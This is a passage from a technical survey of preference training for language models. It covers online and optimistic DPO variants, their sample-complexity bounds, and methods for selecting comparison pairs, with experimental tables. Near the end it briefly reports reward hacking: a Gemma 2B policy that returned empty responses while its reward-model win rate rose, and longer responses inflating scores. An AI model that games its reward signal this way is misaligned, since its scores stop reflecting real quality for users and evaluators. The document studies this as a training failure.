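$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)}{T}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, leaving out a further logarithm. Rewards range from 0 to $R$, $V$ bounds the size of the implicit rewards, and $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies, which must include the optimal one. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and does not depend on how well the starting policy covers the target.

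In place of that coverage it has the coverability coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

This coefficient measures how well the best possible data source $\mu$ could cover all the candidates, whether or not anyone has access to that source. In the two-response example, the coefficient is at most 2, because a source could give each response half the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy is about 268,000 times more likely than the starting policy to give the good response.

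For a single prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any candidate gives each response. If there are a million candidates and each always gives a different response, the coefficient is a million. A language model can concentrate its probability on any of vastly more responses, so the guarantee is probably vacuous for text unless the candidates are much more alike than in this example. Optimism removes the dependence on a poor starting policy, but the learner may still have to rule out a great many possibilities.

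The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, even though the extra term makes the loss non-convex. The prescribed $\alpha$ depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$, which a developer doesn't know.

### Choosing a stronger opponent

The number of comparisons in the XPO bound grows as $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the reward range. Xie and colleagues consider exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, as Huang and colleagues did for offline data. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an online learner can avoid this growth by choosing what to compare its responses with.

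Suppose the starting policy's response has a reward of 0, the current policy's response a reward of 5, and the best response a reward of 6. Telling the latter two apart by comparing each with the starting policy's response takes thousands of comparisons, as noted for χPO. The best response beats the current policy's response 73% of the time, so a few dozen direct comparisons between them would be enough. XPO always draws its second response from the starting policy, so its comparisons become less informative as the policy improves.

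Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages:

1. Fix an opponent, at first the starting policy.
2. Run many rounds in which each pair has one response from the current policy and one from the opponent. The loss includes an optimism term that favours a high predicted chance of beating the opponent.
3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and start the next stage.

Even against a weak opponent, a stage can produce a policy whose responses win clearly more than half the time, which raises the reward by at least a constant amount. After about $R$ stages, the opponent is good enough for the last step of the proof. When a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in win probability. Against a weak opponent, this factor can be as large as $e^R$.

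The total number of comparisons grows as $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward. At $R = 5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000, while $e^{4R}$ is about 485 million. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in the features, which is a poor match for the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve, but an appendix extends it to more general models. The result does not help with fixed data, since an offline learner can't choose new opponents.

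Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent using ordinary iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In one version, both responses came from the latest policy. In the other, the second response came from the starting policy. After three rounds, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. The average reward-model score separated them more clearly. It rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third rounds with both responses from the latest policy, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 with one from the starting policy. (The published table swaps the two third-round scores, judging by the text and the main results.)

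If both responses come from the latest policy, a policy that has settled on one response will only compare that response with itself. Xie and colleagues warn that such sampling can stop exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if the starting policy has good coverage. SE-POPO partly avoids this by keeping the opponent fixed within each stage.

### Learning without optimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, appear to contradict the case for optimism. Their learner fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far, adopts the policy that is optimal for it under the KL penalty, and adds no bonus for exploration. One response in each pair comes from this policy and the other from the starting policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most of order

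$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how often a new comparison can differ substantially from earlier ones. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for XPO.

The KL penalty explains both the fast rate and the large constant. When a policy is optimal for a slightly wrong reward, its shortfall in the penalised objective is approximately the variance of the reward error divided by $2\beta$, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter. At $\beta = 0.1$, a typical error of 0.01 produces a shortfall of about 0.0005.

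The constant arises because the KL penalty limits probability ratios to $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards are between 0 and 1. The starting policy's samples therefore cover every policy worth considering, with a coefficient of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This bound is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, and more than $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$.

The theorem is consistent with the two-response example, in which learning without optimism takes at least about $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons, because both results allow exponential growth in $1/\beta$. Greedy sampling is efficient in the number of rounds for a fixed $\beta$, but the theorem's guarantee is weak when $\beta$ is small. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six possible responses, greedy sampling did about as well as optimistic methods, with a slightly higher total shortfall. The simulations used $\beta = 1$, where exploration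 is easy, so they don't show how the methods would compare at the values of 0.1 or less that developers often use.

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithms and most other factors.

| Method | Comparisons that suffice | When the number becomes very large |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | $C + B^2/\varepsilon^2$ | The starting policy rarely writes the responses that matter |
| XPO | $C_{\text{cov}}\,e^{4R}/\varepsilon^2$ | The candidate policies are very different, or rewards have a wide range |
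| SE-POPO | $d\,R^7/\varepsilon^2$ | Preferences depend on many features |
| Greedy sampling | $d\,e^{1/\beta}/\varepsilon$ | The KL penalty is weak |

The rows measure error differently. For on-policy DPO, $\varepsilon$ is a distance between weights, for SE-POPO it is a shortfall in reward, and for the other two it is a shortfall in KL-penalized reward. So the formulas show what each method is sensitive to, but not which one needs the fewest labels.

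### Experiments with new labels

Experiments on language models give clearer support for collecting new labels than for optimism. The cleanest comparison, in *Coverage Improvement*, used TL;DR summarisation and a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds, with new pairs in each. Offline DPO trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs, so both methods began with the same data. A Pythia reward model with 6.9 billion parameters labelled all the pairs, and GPT-5 mini judged each method's summaries against the starting model's.

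Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved quickly and finished well ahead of offline DPO, which levelled off early and got worse after its first epoch. But the on-policy runs also received about five times as many labels. The experiment therefore shows that new labels help more than repeated training on old ones, but not how much of the gain comes from sampling the current policy. A fairer test would give offline DPO the same number of labels, all on responses from the starting model.

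The other experiments trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models for general chat. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Study | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coverage Improvement* | Offline DPO, three epochs | 32.0 | – | – | 41.3 |
| *Coverage Improvement* | On-policy DPO | 32.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | Iterative DPO | 9.1 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
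| Xie and colleagues | XPO | 9.1 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 29.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Iterative DPO | 10.2 | – | – | 36.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | XPO | 10.2 | – | – | 38.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | SE-POPO | 10.2 | – | – | 40.1 |

On-policy DPO finished about four points above offline DPO, again using more labels. Outside chat, on-policy DPO was ahead by less than a point on three benchmarks, including GSM8K (school math problems), while offline DPO scored 1 to 2 points higher on ARC (science questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

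Xie and colleagues used 20,000 prompts in each round and one pair per prompt, so XPO and iterative DPO each received about 60,000 labels. XPO's win rate was two points higher. The researchers caution that changing the random seed can change the win rate by three or four points, so this gap alone is weak evidence that XPO is better. Chen and colleagues found almost the same gap between the two methods, which makes a small real advantage more likely.

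The experimental set-up affected scores more than the optimism term did. Iterative DPO and XPO both scored about nine points higher in Chen and colleagues' experiments than in Xie and colleagues', although both groups started from similar models. The groups used different labelling models and prompts, among other differences, and it is unclear which of these caused the gap.

The tested version of XPO also differs from the one in the theorem. It sampled both responses from the current policy and reduced $\alpha$ to zero in the third round, so the round with its largest gain over DPO used no optimism term. The term could still have helped indirectly, through the policy and data from the first two rounds.

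Longer responses may explain part of SE-POPO's lead. Its responses averaged 2,358 characters or tokens by the benchmark's count, compared with 2,257 for iterative DPO. Chen and colleagues explain that their simplified optimism term, like XPO's, encourages longer responses. The benchmark's correction for length should remove much of this effect, but perhaps not all.

### When a reward model supplies the labels

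All of these language-model experiments used models instead of people to label comparisons during training. The labeller was either a reward model or a preference model, which compares two responses directly. This makes many rounds of labelling practical, but it also brings back the weakness of two-stage RLHF. If the labeller consistently ranks the wrong response higher, more labels will only teach the policy that mistake more precisely. The convergence theorem for on-policy DPO describes convergence to the labeller's preferences, which may differ from human preferences.

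Chen and colleagues report that SE-POPO also did best on held-out prompts, where it won 73.3% of comparisons and iterative DPO won 72.4%. The same reward model supplied the training labels and judged these responses. They defend this choice by arguing that, in real use, the same people would provide labels during training and judge the finished model. That is reasonable if the reward model stands in for those people. But this test can't detect overoptimization, because a policy that exploits the reward model's errors will score well on it.

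AlpacaEval 2 is a better check because a different model judges the responses. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter SE-POPO model scored 40.1% on it, slightly above the 39.3% scored by a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The smaller model is unlikely to be better in general, so the benchmark probably gives high scores to a narrow set of qualities that also score well with reward models.

Optimism could make errors in the labelling model more damaging. Optimism is safe in online training because new comparisons correct wrong guesses, but only if the labels on unusual responses are reliable, and a reward model is usually least reliable on those responses. If it overrates an unusual response, its labels will confirm the optimistic guess. A gold-reward experiment like that of Gao and colleagues could test this by tracking true quality over many rounds with and without the optimism term, but none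 of these studies included one.

A reward model has one advantage over human labellers in that it scores each response as well as choosing between them. Turning two scores into a single recorded preference discards information. *Coverage Improvement* proves that training on score differences reduces the error at a rate of $1/n$ in the batch size, instead of $1/\sqrt n$, until it reaches a floor set by the reward model's error, which more sampling cannot remove. In the chat experiment, the faster theoretical rate brought no visible gain. A method that used the scores as soft labels won 44.0% of comparisons after three rounds, slightly less than the 45.4% for on-policy DPO.

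## Choosing which comparisons to train on

Comparisons are expensive to collect and to train on, so developers have looked for ways to use fewer. They can filter pairs that are already labelled, which saves training time, or choose which pairs to send to labellers, which saves labels. In several experiments reported in 2025, training on a well-chosen tenth or half of a public data set produced a better chat model than training on the whole set. This is surprising under coverage theory, because removing pairs never adds information about the responses a policy might produce.

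### Better preferred responses or a wider gap

Developers often look for pairs in which one response is much better than the other. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred response matters far more than the gap. Suppose that the preferred responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$, the odds that a recorded comparison between them favours $y$ are then $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$ to $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy reproduces these odds, which gives

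$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues infer that the distribution of rejected responses hardly matters where $\pi_w$ is close to zero. For example, suppose $\pi_w$ gives a good response 68% of the time, an ordinary one 30%, and each of two bad ones 1%, while $\pi_l$ gives the good response 10% of the time, the ordinary one 30%, and the bad ones 50% and 10%. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO gives the good response 86% of the time, and swapping the two bad responses' probabilities under $\pi_l$ does not change that figure.

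However, the formula does not favour the preferred responses in general, because $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ enter it symmetrically. If $\pi_l$ gave the good response 50% of the time and each bad one 10%, DPO would give the good response only 53% of the time. DPO can also do better than the preferred responses it trains on. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, DPO reproduces $\pi_w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it can improve on $\pi_w$. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and $\pi_w$ gives the better one 60% of the time. DPO then gives the better one 98% of the time.

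The experiments support the claim better than the formula does. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received only supervised fine-tuning, with 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, both public data sets. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds.

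| Preferred / rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the best preferred responses with low-ranked ones lowered the win rate by 10.7 points. Replacing the worst rejected responses with high-ranked ones lowered it by 2.9 points. Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend as the quality of the rejected response changes, but on UltraFeedback the win rate falls steadily as that response improves, so a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses probably helps a little.

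In these runs the gap changed along with the preferred response, so the researchers also built data sets that separate the two. Better preferred responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons where the gap was held roughly constant. A wider gap added 0.8 and 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical.

Much of the benefit seems to come from imitation. Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses, without any rejected responses, reached 35.8%, close to DPO's 36.5%. Preferred responses may therefore matter less when the model being trained wrote both responses, because it has less to imitate. The source of the rejected responses also mattered. When 10% of the data used rejected responses sampled from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with no change in the quality of the preferred responses.

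### Keeping a tenth of the pairs

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, select pairs in which one response clearly beats the other. They argue that label noise makes rewards look smaller than they are. Suppose the true reward gap is 1 and noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The better response then wins 61% of the time instead of 73%, and an estimate that doesn't account for the noise puts the gap at 0.45. With a true gap of 4, the estimate is 2.7, a smaller proportional error. Clear pairs are also less likely to be mislabeled.

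Their method, BeeS, measures clarity in two ways and trusts neither alone:

1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs.
2. For every pair in the data set, compute the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, once with an external reward model and once with the small model's implicit reward.
3. Convert each of these margins into a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a margin of $-2$ or less and 1 means a margin near the top of the observed range.
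4. Combine the two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ into $\dfrac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$ and keep the pairs with the highest result.

A pair with two scores of 0.7 gets a combined score of 0.84, while a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.5. The check is useful because the two margins are only weakly correlated.

In the main experiment, the researchers kept 6,000 of about 60,000 pairs and trained Llama 3 8B for two epochs at $\beta = 0.1$. They used UltraFeedback and a variant in which Llama 3 Instruct wrote the responses. The table again gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

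| Starting model and data | Before | Random 6,000 | BeeS 6,000 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 9.6% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.9% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Base, Llama responses | 9.6% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Instruct, Llama responses | 22.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

BeeS clearly beats random selection, but it beats training on the full data set by a smaller margin, 1.4 to 4.1 points. On three other models, its margin over the full data set ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen 2.5 14B to 8.0 for Mistral 7B.

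A smaller experiment suggests that the full-data baseline is sometimes weak. On TL;DR summarisation with a 3-billion-parameter model, 2,000 pairs chosen by BeeS gave a win rate of 83%, 2,000 random pairs gave 47%, and all 92,858 pairs gave 37%. Random pairs are on average no better than the full set, so something other than data quality must have lowered the full run's win rate. That run made about 46 times as many updates, and DPO's quality can peak within a single epoch. Random selection is therefore the fairer baseline, because it uses the same number of updates as BeeS.

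Selecting clear pairs does not prevent overoptimization and may encourage it. Azar and colleagues pointed out that if every remaining pair is one-sided, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy drifts from the reference model. Deng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained on 6,000 high-margin UltraFeedback pairs with $\beta = 0.01$. The models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates dropped by more than ten points.

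### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model. These pairs require distinctions the model cannot learn, and training on them makes it worse. They first show that difficulty is stable. The order in which models learned to rank each of 300 held-out pairs correctly was much the same across 40 runs with four models and different training subsets.

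Selective DPO splits the data into two halves, trains a model on each half, and records each model's DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. After three such splits, every pair has three held-out losses, and the method trains on the pairs with the lowest average. This rule is similar to BeeS because the DPO loss on a pair falls as the implicit reward margin grows, so a low held-out loss means a high held-out margin.

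The researchers trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.01$. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.1% with Selective DPO, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO and 24.4% for WPO, the strongest competing variant. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 24.9% with Selective DPO, 18.2% with ordinary DPO and 23.1% with WPO. The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 points is in win rates without the length correction, and the researchers acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses.

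To test whether model capacity sets the limit, Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes were trained on growing shares of a 7,000-pair data set, with the easiest pairs added first. The best share rose with model size, from 64% for the 3B model to 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. The capacity explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one model family and a curve fitted to noisy scores.

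The evidence against mislabelling is weaker. The researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance did not recover. But if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make three quarters wrong. So the test rules out only the possibility that most of the hard pairs are mislabelled. In a separate test, correcting labels with a reward model raised ordinary DPO's score by less than one point. However, two of the three hardest examples in the paper appear to be mislabelled. Hard pairs are probably a mixture of mislabelled pairs and demanding tasks, and the held-out loss cannot separate them.

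### What a smaller data set costs

Neither filtering method reduces the amount of labeling required. Both compute a margin or a loss that depends on which response was preferred, so someone must label the whole data set before filtering it. BeeS also relies on an external reward model, which required its own preference data to train.

Discarding pairs also saves less computation than one would expect from the number discarded. A common rule of thumb is that evaluating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. The first two rows of the table apply this rule to models with 8 billion parameters, and the last row gives a measured time from an active-selection experiment described below.

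| Method | Labels needed | Work before the final training | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS, 10% of pairs | All | Train a 3B model on 2,000 pairs, then score every pair with an 8B reward model and with the 3B model before and after training | About a third of two epochs of DPO on all pairs |
| Selective DPO, 50% of pairs | All | Train six models on half the data each, then compute three held-out losses per pair | About 4.5 times one epoch of DPO on all pairs |
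| Active selection | Selected pairs only | Generate and score candidates before each round of labels | 20 times as long per round as random selection |

A developer can score the pairs once and reuse the selected ones for many models. This works less well for Selective DPO, because a difficulty ranking from a 3B model helped a 7B model less than the 7B model's own ranking did.

### Spending labels on the most informative pairs

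Active selection chooses pairs before anyone labels them. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, give a rule for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Each candidate pair has a vector $z$, the difference between the features of its two responses. The algorithm, called APO, repeats four steps until the label budget runs out:

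1. Fit the reward weights $\hat\theta$ to the labels collected so far.
2. Compute $H = \lambda I + \sum_s \sigma'(z_s\cdot\hat\theta)\,z_s z_s^\top$, where the sum runs over past comparisons, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This matrix records how much the labels have revealed about each direction in feature space.
3. For every prompt and every pair of responses to it, compute the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$.
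4. Ask for a label on the pair with the highest uncertainty.

The final policy uses the average of the fitted weights. Its shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of labels.

The argument against uniform sampling uses an example with $N$ prompts and two responses to each. On all but one prompt, the feature difference between the better and the worse response is $(1, 0)$. On the remaining prompt it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response scores $\alpha/2 higher on every prompt. With far fewer labels than prompts, a uniform sample will probably miss the unusual prompt. If it does, and every label favours the better response, the best-fitting weights of length $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$, which rank the responses correctly on every prompt except the unusual one.

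With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, the probability of this happening is at least 98%, and the policy loses about 11.5 units of reward on the unusual prompt. APO would query that prompt within its first two labels, because its features point in a direction that the other prompts give no information about. But the result depends on measuring quality by the worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is about 0.0001, which is too small to detect in a win rate.

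Das and colleagues report that a batch version of APO improved on uniform sampling for GPT-2 on film reviews and for Gemma 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A more recent test found no consistent saving. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random selection in online DPO, with the same label budget for both. When GPT-5 mini labelled and judged responses for harmlessness, random selection won more often on all three models:

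| Model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

With a strong open reward model as the labeller, active and random selection were closer, and active selection led on one model by less than a point. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses sampled from the current policy are already informative enough for random selection to work well.

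Their rule differs from APO. It picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The policy already ranks those pairs with confidence, so their labels may add little information. The experiment is good evidence against one popular heuristic but weaker evidence about APO. Active selection took 181 seconds per round instead of 9. With human labellers, three more minutes of computing time could be worthwhile if it reduced the number of labels needed, but it did not do so in this experiment.

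### Does selection contradict coverage theory?

The results for preferred responses fit coverage theory well. A data set of low-ranked and worst responses contains almost nothing that a good policy would generate, so such a policy has a large coverage coefficient. Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO update leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it is absent from the data. That cannot hold for a real language model, because updates on one response affect others, as likelihood displacement shows.

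Random selection also behaves roughly as the theory predicts. Keeping a random tenth of the pairs multiplies a bound of the form $\sqrt{C/n}$ by about 3.2, and the random subset did worse than the full data in all four 8B comparisons. It is unclear why a selected subset of the same size does better than the full data.

The theorems assume that every label follows the Bradley-Terry model, so label noise is part of the answer, but probably not all of it. If labellers reverse a share $\epsilon$ of labels at random, $n$ comparisons between closely matched responses are worth about $(1-2\epsilon)^2n$ clean ones. For 61,135 pairs to be worth less than 6,000 clean ones, $\epsilon$ would have to exceed 34%. Systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for verbose answers, could do more damage with fewer wrong labels, because they do not average out.

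A small subset can compete with the full data set more easily when many comparisons carry the same information. Under the scaling formula of Aouad and colleagues, going from 6,000 comparisons to 60,000 adds only about 12% to the attainable gain, so a modest improvement in quality could outweigh a tenfold reduction in quantity. The formula is only a rough guide for DPO because it comes from explicit reward models and data sets with 300 comparisons per prompt.

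Narrow evaluations may also miss skills that a model loses through filtering. AlpacaEval 2 mostly tests general chat, while the harder pairs in the study of difficulty often involved calculation or languages other than English. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Some of this drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but Selective DPO also scored below DPO on the other three models, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%, as we would expect if the discarded pairs had covered skills that the chat benchmark does not test.

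A win rate can be misleading even on the prompts it covers. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma 2B learned to return empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. None of these studies plots quality against KL divergence for both selected and full data, so we do not know whether selection raises peak quality or only stops training before quality declines.
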